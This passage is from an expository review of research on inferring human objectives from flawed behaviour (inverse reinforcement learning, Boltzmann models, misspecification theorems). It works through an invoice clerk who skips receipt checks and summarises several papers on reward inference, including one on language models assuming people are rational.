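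Freedman and colleagues simulated a robot crossing grids with patches of lava. A simulated person picked the best path from one set of options, and a learner interpreted the choice as if it came from a different set. The researchers ran 24 trials for each of five kinds of mismatch and measured regret, the reward lost compared with using the correct set. The median regret was zero for every kind, so using the wrong set often lost no reward.

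In the worst kind of mismatch, however, mean regret was 2.06 and one trial reached 24.7. The learner's set included the best path but the person's did not, and the person's set included paths that were missing from the learner's. In one example, the person had only bad paths to choose from and took the least bad, which was the worst path in the learner's set, so the learner inferred that the person wanted to spend as long as possible in the lava.

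Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large set of assumed options, because this makes the worst kind of mismatch less likely. The advice wouldn't help with the broken receipts, where the developer's set is already too large. Their trials also drew most of the option sets at random, whereas in an office the missing option may often be the prescribed step itself, because people commonly work around a step when its tool is broken.

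The inferred values also depend on how the developer divides up the options. Suppose the clerk can open a receipt with a button or a keyboard shortcut, uses each for 10 percent of invoices, and skips the receipt for the rest. If the developer counts the button and the shortcut as separate actions, skipping appears to be worth ln(8)/β more than either, or 2.08 with β = 1. If the developer counts them as one action, the difference is 1.39, even though the clerk's behaviour is the same. Developers who work with raw clicks face this problem constantly, since most programs offer several ways to do the same thing.

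### Noise or private information

Economists use the same formula but interpret the randomness differently. Daniel McFadden, who developed their version, the multinomial logit model, recalled in Access Magazine that he had drawn on the work of Thurstone and Luce, among others. In this version the value of each action has two parts:

value of *a* = *V*(*a*) + ε(*a*)

The analyst can work out *V*(*a*) from the record, but only the worker sees ε(*a*). The worker always picks the action with the highest *V*(*a*) + ε(*a*). If the ε terms are independent and follow the double exponential distribution, the analyst sees Boltzmann choices, with 1/β measuring the spread of ε. Rawat and Rust, who compare the two traditions, note that when a worker doesn't pick the action with the highest *V*(*a*), Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning treats the choice as an error, while economists treat it as a response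 to something the analyst cannot see.

This changes what the invoice log means. Suppose that the clerk can recognise risky invoices without opening the receipt, perhaps from earlier dealings with the supplier. One invoice in five is risky, with an expected overcharge of $15, and the others are sound. The average is still $3 per invoice. The clerk checks the risky fifth and skips the rest, which again gives a skip rate of 80 percent. Over 1,000 invoices the results are:

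| Who handles the invoices | Checks | Cost of checking | Loss prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk | 200 risky invoices | $200 | $3,000 | $2,800 |
| An agent that always checks | 1,000 | $1,000 | $3,000 | $2,000 |
| A clone that samples | 200 at random | $200 | $600 | $400 |
| An agent that never checks | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The clone reproduces the clerk's skip rate exactly but loses most of the benefit, because it doesn't know which invoices to check. So matching the rate is a poor test of an agent when the worker may have used information the agent lacks. An agent that strictly followed the manual would do better than the clone here, though worse than the clerk.

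An agent can learn the clerk's skill only if the trace contains the information the clerk uses. If the warning sign, such as an unfamiliar bank account number, is on the screen, a model trained on screenshots can learn to check those invoices, and much of the apparent randomness disappears. If the clerk is relying on a phone call from last month, training on the trace won't recover that information. The call's lasting influence also violates the usual assumption that ε is independent from one decision to the next, since a clerk who distrusts a supplier today will probably distrust it next week. Rawat and Rust call that assumption restrictive and say economists make it largely for ease of computation.

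The record of choices is not enough to tell a careless clerk from an expert one, because both skip 80 percent of checks and the formula fits both equally well. An audit of the skipped invoices could reveal the difference. The careless clerk from the original example would miss about $2,400 of overcharging in the 800 unread receipts, while the expert, who recognises risky invoices, would miss none.

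## What can and cannot be proved about inferring objectives from flawed behaviour

Several theorems show how little a developer can learn from a log of choices about what people want, and what else the developer would have to know about the clerks to work it out.

### Rewards and planners

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a pair (*p*, *R*), where *R* is a reward function and *p* is a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill and biases. The person's behaviour is the policy π = *p*(*R*), and the learner must infer the pair from π.

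They assume that the learner knows π perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that have never come up, so more data can't help. Even then, every reward function remains possible. For any *R*, there is a planner that ignores *R* and always produces π. Here are three explanations of the clerk who skips 80 percent of checks:

| What the clerk values | How the clerk plans | What an agent maximising that reward does |
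|---|---|---|
| Skipping is worth 1.39 more than checking | Boltzmann model, β = 1 | Never checks |
| Checking is worth 2 more than skipping | Boltzmann model, β = −0.69 | Always checks |
| Nothing | Skips 80 percent of checks whatever the reward | Has no reason to do either |

Compromise doesn't help much. An agent that checks half the invoices incurs half the loss of the wrong choice, whether the clerk really prefers skipping or checking. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general result that, whatever policy an agent follows, its loss under some possible reward is at least half the worst possible loss.

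A milder ambiguity remains even when the planner is known, because adding a constant to every value doesn't change a Boltzmann chooser's behaviour. Rawat and Rust mention a 2026 result showing that the developer can identify the reward exactly if they know a policy whose expected reward is zero in every situation. For example, knowing that leaving an invoice in the queue is worth zero fixes the values of the other actions. The developer must still settle on a planner first.

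### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. They then construct three pairs that are always close to the minimum:

- an empty reward, with a planner that produces the observed policy regardless;
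- a reward for doing whatever the policy does, with a planner that always takes the most rewarding action;
- the same reward and planner with both signs reversed, so that the person dislikes everything they do and always picks the worst option.

Each explanation needs little more than a program for the clerk's policy. If a learner inferred a reward for following that policy, it would treat the clerk as perfectly rational and every skipped check as correct.

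A more realistic pair has to specify how strongly each bias acts. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A program that separates preferences from biases has to get such details right, so Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, with informal arguments, that a realistic pair would be longer than the three artificial ones.

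This conjecture is the weakest part of their case. Human behaviour is complicated, and the shortest program that reproduces it may well do so by representing what the person wants and how they plan. The artificial pairs, which contain a copy of the policy, would then be slightly longer than the realistic pair, so a search for short programs would find the realistic pair first.

The reversed version of the realistic pair is harder to dismiss. Negating both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour the same and adds only a few symbols to the program. Under a standard simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a program's weight, so a ten-bit difference would give odds of about a thousand to one against the reversed pair. Those odds are substantial, but the size of the difference depends on the programming language. More observations can't change the odds, because both pairs predict the same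 behaviour.

Physicists also explain events by combining two things, laws and initial conditions, and simplicity serves them well because they mostly want predictions. Every planner-reward pair that fits the clerk predicts the clerk equally well, so the choice of pair causes no trouble until a developer takes the reward out and gives it to an agent that plans differently. Penalising slow programs as well as long ones doesn't solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the artificial pairs survive this penalty, although two of the pairs need an extra assumption about how planners read rewards.

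They conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which rewards are plausible and what counts as sensible planning. People evidently share many of these assumptions, since they often agree on when someone is being irrational.

Evidence about how a person reached a decision can also help. In one of their examples, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and have judged from the cards that she is ahead. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two rewards are exact opposites, but we could easily tell them apart if we saw whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's manner. A clerk's admission that "I should really open these" would also be good evidence about the skipped receipts, provided the learner assumes the clerk means it.

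### The firm's aims and the clerk's effort

The clerk's reward probably mixes the firm's aims with private effort. Let *a* be the value the clerk puts on a dollar of the firm's money, and *e* the private cost of a check, such as the tedium of reading receipts. A check gains the firm $2 on average, so skipping is worth more to the clerk than checking by

*d* = *e* − 2*a*

With β = 1, the log gives *d* = 1.39. This value is equally consistent with a clerk who doesn't care about the firm and finds checks a little tedious (*a* = 0, *e* = 1.39) and with a loyal clerk who finds them exhausting (*a* = 5, *e* = 11.39).

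The firm wants an agent to share the clerk's concern for the firm's money but not the clerk's boredom. An agent that maximises the clerk's whole reward never checks, however loyal the clerk was, whereas one that maximises only the part about the firm's money always checks, as long as *a* is above zero. The developer therefore needs to know *a* and *e* separately, but can learn only the combination *e* − 2*a* from the log.

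Observing behaviour at different stakes narrows the possibilities. At the firm whose clerks skip more checks on small invoices than on large ones, the fitted weights were 2.85 on a dollar of effort and 0.33 on a dollar of loss. Some of the effort weight is legitimate, because the firm pays for the clerks' time. If the firm values a dollar of time and a dollar of loss equally, 0.33 of the effort weight reflects the firm's aims and the other 2.52 reflects the clerks' own interests.

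Even the weight on losses may partly reflect the clerks' own interests, since they might check large invoices mainly to avoid blame for a large mistake. The model also fits the log equally well if we reverse the signs of both weights and of β, although it then describes clerks who are trying to waste time and lose money but tend to do the opposite.

### How wrong the model of the clerk can be

In practice, developers avoid the general problem by choosing a planner in advance, usually the Boltzmann model. This planner is bound to be somewhat wrong. A learner can still find a reward that fits, but *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that it need not be the reward people actually have. The paper's bounds on the error from limited data hold only if people behave as the model assumes.

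*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) shows exactly which errors in the planner are harmless. It considers a learner that has unlimited data but assumes the wrong model of the behaviour that produced it. An error is harmless if, whatever the true reward, the inferred reward has the same optimal policies as the true one.

The optimality model assumes that people take only the best actions, so it cannot treat any action as a mistake. The careful clerk skips 20 percent of checks. The learner infers that checking and skipping are equally good, because an optimal person would do both only if they were. The agent then has no reason to check. If the learner applied the model strictly, one skipped check in a thousand invoices would have the same effect.

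The Boltzmann model tolerates much more. Its inferred reward has the right optimal policies if, in every situation, people take every action at least occasionally and take the best action most often. β can be wrong or vary between situations, and the errors needn't follow the Boltzmann formula at all. For example, the result still holds if a clerk gets careless late in the afternoon, as long as checking remains the more common choice. The requirement that every action be taken occasionally is mostly technical, because a sensible algorithm should treat an action it has never seen as rare rather than impossible.

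A shared shortcut is therefore harmless only while it is less common than the best action. If the firm would want every check done, the guarantee holds for clerks who skip 20 percent of checks but fails for those who skip 80 percent, however many there are. With more than two options, the best action has to be the most common one but doesn't need a majority. The two conditions are necessary as well as sufficient, so a better algorithm based on the same Boltzmann model could not extend the guarantee to clerks who skip 80 percent of checks.

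Skalse and Abate also apply a stricter test, in which the inferred reward must rank all policies correctly, not just identify the best one. The full ranking matters if, for example, an agent has time for only some of the checks and must choose between imperfect policies. Inference with the Boltzmann model still passes this test if β is wrong, but not if the model is wrong in any other way.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the loss from a wrong β grows at most with the square of the relative error. The analysis assumes that a reward close to the true one explains the person's behaviour. This assumption fails for the 80 percent clerk, whose choices imply a preference opposite to the firm's.

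A learner also needs to know how much people discount the future and what is likely to follow each action. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines small errors in the learner's assumptions about both. It measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies the same way, to 1, when they rank them in opposite ways.

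They proved that an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor can put the inferred reward about 0.5 or more from the true one. Suppose an action earns $950 now and costs $1,000 one month later. With a monthly discount factor of 0.95, the two amounts cancel, so a learner that assumes 0.95 can't tell whether the clerk's reward includes them. If the true factor is 0.96, they add up to a loss of $10, which outweighs the $2 benefit of a check. Small errors about the consequences of actions, such as how often an unread receipt hides an overcharge, can distort the inferred reward by similar amounts.

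Slightly inaccurate records of behaviour can also mislead a learner. With β = 1, a clerk who values skipping a check $0.01 more than doing it will skip 50.25 percent of checks, and a clerk with the opposite preference will skip 49.75 percent. A skip rate estimated from 1,000 invoices has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, so the learner can't tell these clerks apart. Often this won't matter, because the agent loses little by choosing the worse of two nearly equal options. It matters more if the clerk chose almost at random out of carelessness, because with β = 0.001 the same behaviour would reflect a difference of $10 per invoice.

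These are worst-case results, and they allow reward functions of almost any form. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the candidate reward functions might avoid some of the problems. A reward with just two weights, one for effort and one for loss, can't include a hidden $950 gain and $1,000 cost. However, the restriction helps only if the true reward is still among the candidates, and two weights can't represent a clerk's fear of blame. Small errors in the log matter less for the 80 percent clerk, who is far from indifferent.

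### Declaring who is careful

A developer can supply the missing normative assumption by saying how good each demonstrator is. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) builds on this idea with a method that needs no model of how people make mistakes. The developer states a bound, ε, on how far each demonstrator might be from optimal. For each demonstrator, the method keeps every reward under which that person falls short of optimal by no more than ε. The feasible reward set is the intersection of these sets across all demonstrators.

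In symbols, let *d* be the share of time a policy spends on each action in each situation, with later steps discounted, so that its average reward is *r*·*d*. Its shortfall is

SubOpt(*r*, *d*) = max *r*·*d*′ − *r*·*d*

where the maximum runs over all possible policies *d*′. A reward *r* is feasible if SubOpt(*r*, *d*ₖ) ≤ εₖ for every demonstrator *k*. Rewards can't be negative and must add up to one, because otherwise a developer could make anyone look nearly optimal by shrinking all the rewards.

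Take a single decision, with a reward of *x* for checking and 1 − *x* for skipping. The clerk who skips 80 percent of the time earns 0.2*x* + 0.8(1 − *x*), or 0.8 − 0.6*x*, on average. The best policy earns *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. If the developer declares the clerk to be within 0.1 of optimal, then

(1 − *x*) − (0.8 − 0.6*x*) ≤ 0.1, so *x* ≥ 0.25

*x* − (0.8 − 0.6*x*) ≤ 0.1, so *x* ≤ 0.56

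The table shows how the range changes with the declared levels, and with a colleague who checks 90 percent of the time.

| Demonstrators and declared levels | Feasible values of *x* |
|---|---|
| Clerk, within 0.1 | 0.25 to 0.56 |
| Clerk, within 0.8 | 0 to 1 |
| Clerk, within 0.8, and colleague, within 0.1 | 0.44 to 1 |
| Clerk and colleague, both within 0.1 | 0.44 to 0.56 |

Suppose that skipping is worth nothing, so *x* = 1. The clerk's true shortfall is then 0.8, and declaring it to be 0.1 rules out the true value of *x*. With the correct level, the clerk's log rules out nothing, but the colleague's log narrows the range because the developer knows who is careful. Adding a thousand more clerks like the first, each declared to have a shortfall of at most 0.8, would leave the range at 0.44 to 1.

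Some values in that range are still below 0.5, where skipping is better. Kim and colleagues choose the single reward that most favours the demonstrators' average behaviour over a baseline policy that is known or assumed to be much worse. If there is no natural baseline, they suggest a policy that acts at random. The clerk and the colleague together check 55 percent of the time, more than the random policy's 50 percent, so the method gives *x* = 1 and the agent always checks. If a second clerk like the first is added, the average falls to 43 percent, so the method gives *x* = 0.44 and the agent never checks.

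The random policy is a poor baseline here because it checks more often than the clerks do. A policy that never checks would be a better baseline and would let the method recover *x* = 1. But to choose it, the developer must already know that never checking is bad.

### What the method guarantees

Kim and colleagues prove two bounds on how misleading a feasible reward can be. They measure this by the gap, the largest shortfall that a truly optimal policy *d*\* has under any feasible reward. One bound is

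Gap ≤ min (‖*d* − *d*\*‖₁ + ε)

where the minimum runs over the demonstrators and mixtures of them, and ‖*d* − *d*\*‖₁ adds up the differences between the two policies' shares of time. If always checking is optimal, the colleague's shares are 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 1 and 0. The distance is 0.2, and adding the declared level of 0.1 gives a bound of 0.3. The actual gap is 0.11, because at *x* = 0.44 always checking earns 0.44 and always skipping earns 0.56. A single careful colleague is enough for this bound, however many careless clerks are in the data.

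The other bound can hold even if no demonstrator is close to optimal, provided every seriously wrong reward conflicts with at least one demonstrator's declared maximum shortfall. A reward is seriously wrong if the optimal policy falls short by more than δ under it. For each such reward, there must be a correct reward under which some demonstrator's shortfall is within δ of the declared maximum. Moving from the correct reward to the wrong one must also raise the optimal policy's return by more than that demonstrator's. The demonstrator's shortfall under the wrong reward then exceeds the declared maximum, which rules that reward out. If every seriously wrong reward can be ruled out this way, the gap is at most δ.

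This condition can't hold when the task is a single choice between checking and skipping, because any change in the reward that favours skipping helps the clerk more than it helps someone who always checks. The bound is useful only for tasks with several parts, where different people get different parts right.

Maximum entropy methods can fail even when the first bound is close to zero. Kim and colleagues prove that enough bad demonstrators can outweigh a nearly perfect one, even in a version that sets each demonstrator's β from the declared level. For example, suppose the colleague who checks 90 percent of the time has β = 5, and clerks who never check have β = 0.5. If each person's log counts equally, nine such clerks are enough to make skipping look better, because a low β weakens each clerk's evidence without removing it. In the feasible-set method, adding clerks declared within 1 of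 optimal has no effect, because their logs rule out nothing.

Ranking methods, which learn a reward from judgements that one demonstration is better than another, can also fail. The counterexample has three actions, which we can think of as reading the receipt, glancing at it and ignoring it. One person always reads it, two mostly glance at it and one always ignores it. The developer ranks each of the first three people above the last. In two of these three comparisons, the higher-ranked person mostly glances, so the best-fitting reward assigns all the value to glancing and none to reading. But the developer never compares the person who reads with the two who glance, so the example doesn't show that ranking usually fails.

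Kim and colleagues also tested their method on a simulated 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that move a traveller to another square. In one test, each demonstrator knew about only one portal and otherwise took the best route that ignored portals. With one demonstrator, the optimal policy's shortfall under the learned reward was 0.389. With 20 demonstrators, it fell to 0.043, although only one of them knew about each portal. The maximum entropy method barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550.

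They obtained a similar result with a small language model and five demonstrators, each of whom could use only one of five arithmetic tools correctly. With all five demonstrators, the learned scores ranked a correct answer above a nearly correct one 75 percent of the time. The maximum entropy method averaged 32 percent, which is worse than chance.

These experiments suggest that the method can overcome a mistake that almost everyone makes, provided at least one person gets each part right. However, the simulated travellers all wanted to reach the same place and lacked only knowledge, whereas clerks may know how to check a receipt and prefer not to.

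All the guarantees assume that the declared levels don't rule out the true reward. Overrating someone is risky even if they are very careful. If the developer declares the colleague perfect, the only feasible value is *x* = 0.5, because only an indifferent person could sometimes check and sometimes skip without losing anything. When the levels are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data. In an office, that would require outcome labels or some other measure of good work.

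Calculating a clerk's level directly would require knowing how much the skipped checks mattered, which is much of what the developer hoped to infer. A manager would probably find it easier to say which colleague is generally careful. The method could then apply that judgement to hundreds of small decisions whose value nobody has worked out, but it would also tend to treat that colleague's habitual shortcuts as good practice.

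## Tests of reward inference on simulated and real people

Theorems about reward inference mostly describe worst cases. To measure how well it works despite ordinary human failings, researchers have to compare the inferred reward with the true one, but nobody knows exactly what a real person wants. Most experiments therefore use simulated people, whose rewards and biases the researchers choose.

### When a bias helps

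Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated biased people by changing the standard formula for planning ahead, one part at a time. An optimal planner values an action by its immediate reward plus the value of what is likely to follow, and takes the action with the highest total. Distorting the probabilities in this formula produces either an optimist or someone who overestimates their control over chance events. Reducing the weight on later rewards produces a shortsighted person. A learner that knew each simulated person's exact bias then inferred the reward from up to 30 of their actions.

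Biases often made the inference more accurate. In 20 small random environments, every kind of bias but one had at least one strength at which the learner identified the reward better than from a perfectly rational person. The exception was a bias in how people perceive gains and losses. Many other strengths made the inference worse, especially the most extreme ones.

In one example, a walker crosses an icy grid with a hole and two rewards. The larger reward is worth 4, and the smaller one is worth either 1 or nothing. A farsighted walker detours around the hole towards the larger reward in both cases, so the walk contains no information about the smaller one. A walker who plans only five steps ahead heads for the smaller reward only if it is worth 1. A learner that knows how far ahead the walker plans can therefore tell the two cases apart.

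The effect was large in a driving simulation. Each driver wanted to merge into a lane with two slower cars, and the learner had to infer which of four weights the driver put on keeping up speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between the two cars whatever the weight, so the learner gave the true weight a geometric average probability of 25 percent, no better than guessing. Drivers who planned three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they put enough weight on speed, and the average probability rose to 50 percent.

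Imperfect clerks can be informative for the same reason. When clerks skip more checks on small invoices than on large ones, an agent can learn from the log how they weigh money against effort. If they had checked every invoice, it could have learned only that they thought checking was worth the trouble.

### The cost of assuming the wrong bias

Chan and colleagues then gave the learner the usual Boltzmann model in place of the correct one. Accuracy fell by much more than it had varied from one bias to another. The learner could even end up less accurate than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. Suppose the walker plans at most four steps ahead and goes to a small reward nearby because the large one is more than four steps away. A learner that assumes the walker considered both will conclude that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one.

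A shortsighted clerk could mislead a learner in the same way. Suppose the clerk would hate to be blamed for an overpayment but skips every check, because the audit is months away and the clerk never thinks that far ahead. The learner starts with two equally likely possibilities: the clerk minds overpayments and skips 12 percent of checks, or doesn't mind and skips 80 percent. After one skipped check, the learner assigns a probability of only 13 percent to the clerk minding, which is the truth. After three, it assigns 0.3 percent. If the learner accounted for how shortsighted the clerk was, the skipped checks would not change the odds.

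A rough model of the bias may be enough. In many of the simulations, a learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that used the Boltzmann model. So did a learner that confused two kinds of shortsightedness (planning a fixed number of steps ahead and discounting later rewards too steeply).

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, examined how error in the inferred reward grows with error in the assumed model of people. They first showed that a small error in the model can produce a large error in the reward. For any task with continuous actions, any set of recorded actions and any assumed model, there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, and whose most likely actions are the recorded ones, but whose true reward is very different from the inferred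 one. The squared distance between the two rewards is more than half the largest possible.

For example, suppose people pick a number between 0 and 1, some preferring high numbers and others low ones. A learner sees someone pick exactly 1 and infers that they like high numbers. But people who like low numbers might have a fixation on a range near 1 that is so narrow they hardly ever pick from it. The learner would then be completely wrong about what this choice means, even though its model of their behaviour is almost right in general.

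This construction needs a quirk at exactly the recorded actions, which is unlikely in practice. For better-behaved cases, Hong and colleagues proved that

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/*c*) × *D*

Here *D* is the average divergence between what the person does and what the model predicts for someone with that person's true reward. The constant *c* measures how sharply the fit worsens as the assumed reward moves away from the best-fitting one. The bound requires the fit to worsen steadily, a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising a reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. Most natural behaviour probably meets this condition, but the paper includes a simple grid that doesn't, where moving up is best if the reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

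For the invoice clerk, the bound is too loose to be useful. With β = 1, the Boltzmann model predicts that a clerk who shares the firm's aims will skip 12 percent of checks. The real clerk skips 80 percent, which makes *D* about 1.23. If the learner considers values of skipping between −2 and 2, *c* is about 0.105, so the bound allows an error of up to 4.8. The actual error is 3.4, because the learner infers a value of 1.39 when the true value is −2. A developer also can't calculate *D* from the log, because *D* depends on the true reward.

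Hong and colleagues tested the relationship on simulated biases and then on recordings of ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's position from how people flew. People tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, so a learner that assumed a skilled pilot would tend to put the pad in the wrong place. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the recorded play, then changed the learner's assumed model of the pilot step by step from near-optimal towards this imitation. The error in the inferred position fell steadily as the model got closer to the imitation.

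This is encouraging evidence that better models of people give better rewards. However, there was only one unknown number to infer. The players also presumably all wanted to land on the pad but lacked the skill, whereas a better model of a clerk may only recover the clerk's own aims more accurately.

### Learning the bias from data

A developer who doesn't know the bias might be able to learn it. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, trained a neural network to imitate how a person plans. Given a task and a reward, the network predicts the person's behaviour. The researchers could then work backwards through the trained network to find the reward that best explained new behaviour.

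Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone isn't enough to separate a person's reward from their way of planning, so the method needs extra assumptions. Both versions assume the person plans the same way across similar tasks. One version also assumes the researchers know what the person wanted in some of the tasks, and it learns the person's planning bias from those. The other assumes the person is close to optimal, and starts from a network trained on simulated optimal behaviour.

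Shah and colleagues tested both versions on 12 simulated people moving around grids with seven rewarding or punishing squares. Six were consistent. One of these was optimal, and the other five had biases such as overconfidence or giving in to nearby temptations. The remaining six were noisy versions of the first six. The table shows how much of the maximum reward an agent earned when it planned with the inferred reward.

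| Learner | Consistent people | Noisy people | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimal behaviour | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann behaviour | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network that learns the bias, with some rewards known | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network that learns the bias, starting near optimal | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Exact planner, without a network | 96% | 48% | 72% |

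Learning the bias gained 7 to 10 percentage points over the Boltzmann assumption. But Shah and colleagues concluded that using a neural network lost more than learning the bias gained, because the network only approximates planning. They based this on the optimal person, for whom an exact planner earned 98 percent and the learned networks earned 86 to 89 percent.

For noisy people, however, both learned versions did much better than the exact planner, which did about as badly as the network that assumed optimal behaviour. An exact planner with the right level of noise might have matched them, but the developer would have to know that level. Since workplace records are noisy, learning the bias may be more worthwhile than the paper's conclusion implies.

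The second version needed the assumption of near-optimality. Without the near-optimal start, the agent earned only 3 percent of the maximum reward. Yet on new grids this version predicted 72 percent of the optimal person's actions, compared with 64 percent for the version with the near-optimal start. A developer who chose between the two by how well they predicted a held-out part of the log would pick the one that earned less reward.

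To apply the known-rewards version to an office, a firm would need some tasks where it knew what the clerks wanted. It might create one by auditing every invoice for a week and paying clerks for each overcharge they caught. But clerks might plan differently that week, and Shah and colleagues themselves call the assumption of constant planning strong.

Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, took the reward as known and inferred what a person fails to notice. Their simulated drivers crossed a grid containing ice, traffic cones and parked cars. Each driver considered only some of these objects when planning, and chose them by weighing the benefit of noticing an object against the effort, with an added bias towards or against each type.

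The team simulated 1,000 drivers and estimated their biases from 125 drives each. It estimated a tendency to ignore cones more accurately than a tendency to ignore parked cars. Hitting a cone lost a driver 10 points, while hitting a parked car lost 100 and ended the drive. A parked car was usually dangerous enough to overcome the drivers' bias, so the bias had little effect on their driving. If clerks behave similarly, a log will contain little evidence of their inattention to large risks, though it will contain good evidence of their inattention to small ones. An agent trained to copy them might then face a large risk that looks unimportant, having seen few examples of how people handle such risks.

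### Doing a job and teaching it

Many inference methods treat recorded people as demonstrators, although most employees in a log are just doing their jobs. People behave differently when they are trying to teach. In *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016), 58 people crossed a grid of coloured tiles to reach a goal. Each of three colours was either safe or lost them 2 points when they stepped on it, and they knew which colours were safe. One group earned points only for their own crossing. The other group also earned whatever another person would score on a different grid after watching them.

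People in the second group wandered through several safe colours and walked back and forth between them. They revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the first group. A standard inference algorithm recovered the true rewards more accurately from their paths, even though it didn't account for their wish to teach. The first group mostly took efficient routes, which contain little information about the tiles people didn't need to cross.

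A developer who doesn't know whether people were teaching has to assume one or the other. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, proved that mistaking ordinary behaviour for teaching is the worse error. In their example, a learner wants to know whether people may walk on the grass. If they may, someone on an errand uses the grass and the pavement equally often, while a teacher always uses the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the learner starts with even odds and sees someone on an errand using the pavement. The probability that grass is forbidden should rise to two thirds, but a learner that mistakes the person for a teacher will be certain that it is forbidden.

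The proof covers any task in which the person and the learner share the same payoff, and it takes two steps:

- A learner that expects ordinary behaviour does at least as well with a teacher as with someone just doing the task, because a teacher's behaviour is by definition at least as helpful to it.
- With someone just doing the task, this learner also does at least as well as one that expects teaching, because it has the right model.

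So a learner that expects teaching and sees ordinary behaviour can never do better than one that makes the opposite mistake.

In the invoice log, a learner that assumes the worker is teaching it would treat each skipped check as a deliberate message that checks don't matter, since a teacher who valued them would have done them. A developer might encourage this mistake by labelling ordinary logs as expert demonstrations when giving them to a language model. Ho, Cushman and colleagues point out in a later paper that pauses, repetitions and exaggerations carry special meaning only if both sides understand that the person is demonstrating. In an office log, a pause may only mean that the worker took a phone call.

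Milli and Dragan also tested the two learners on the paths from the coloured-tile experiment. The learner that expected ordinary behaviour did slightly better even with people who were trying to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant. One reason is that the teaching model was the better fit for only 70 percent of the people asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, accuracy fell to 90 percent for the learner that expected teaching and hardly changed for the other. The mixture explains only part of the gap, so real teachers must also depart from the model in other ways.

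Giving the learner a mixed model that fitted the teachers much better did not improve its inferences. Milli and Dragan proved with a small example that one model can predict what people do better than another and still be worse for inferring what they want. This happened with the network that Shah and colleagues trained without a near-optimal start.

Another option is to ask people to demonstrate whatever the log leaves unclear. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes someone teaching a robot to carry a cup of coffee past a laptop. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, so its distance from the laptop varies from one demonstration to the next. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or wasn't attending to it.

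Their method gives each feature of the task its own rationality parameter, so it can model a person who is careful about one feature and careless about another. It looks for features that vary a lot across demonstrations, using simulations to estimate how much variation to expect when a person is attending to a feature and when they aren't. A language model helps restrict the search to features that people probably care about. The robot names the uncertain feature, asks for new demonstrations that take it into account, and gives these more weight for that feature. In simulations and in a study with a real robot arm, the method recovered rewards significantly better with these targeted requests than with random requests or no requests.

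This approach would probably suit an office, because a developer can show clerks a specific gap and ask how an agent should handle it. But a clerk who knows that the employer is watching may demonstrate the official procedure, including the obsolete address form. The method could also miss the most widespread shortcuts, because it relies on variation in what clerks do. That variation should be noticeable if they skip 80 percent of checks, but if they skip every check, there is none, and the method would treat skipping as their consistent aim.

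### Language models that interpret people

A developer may instead give a log to a language model and ask what the workers are trying to achieve. The answer depends on the model's assumptions about people. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested these assumptions in models available in spring 2024, now several generations old.

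The researchers first asked models to predict which of two gambles people would choose, in 9,831 problems with recorded human answers. When GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with choosing the gamble of higher expected value, while people's real choices correlated at only 0.48. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's predictions were less rational but also less accurate. When the researchers asked it to predict the choices of monkeys, its answers were closer to people's real choices.

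They then tested how the models infer preferences from choices. The models saw 47 choices between sets of sweets and judged how strongly each choice showed a liking for one particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.95 with the ranking from a rational model, the Boltzmann model run backwards, and at 0.97 with people's ranking. People depart from rationality in their own choices but interpret other people's choices as if they were rational, and GPT-4o interpreted the choices in the same way.

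A model like this would probably infer from the invoice log that the clerks had good reason to skip the checks. A manager reviewing that conclusion might well find it plausible, since people tend to make the same assumption. Human review would then be a weak safeguard against this error. But this prediction extrapolates from choices between sweets, which involve no prescribed procedure. A model with some knowledge of bookkeeping might recognise the shortcut, because it has evidence from outside the log that receipts matter.

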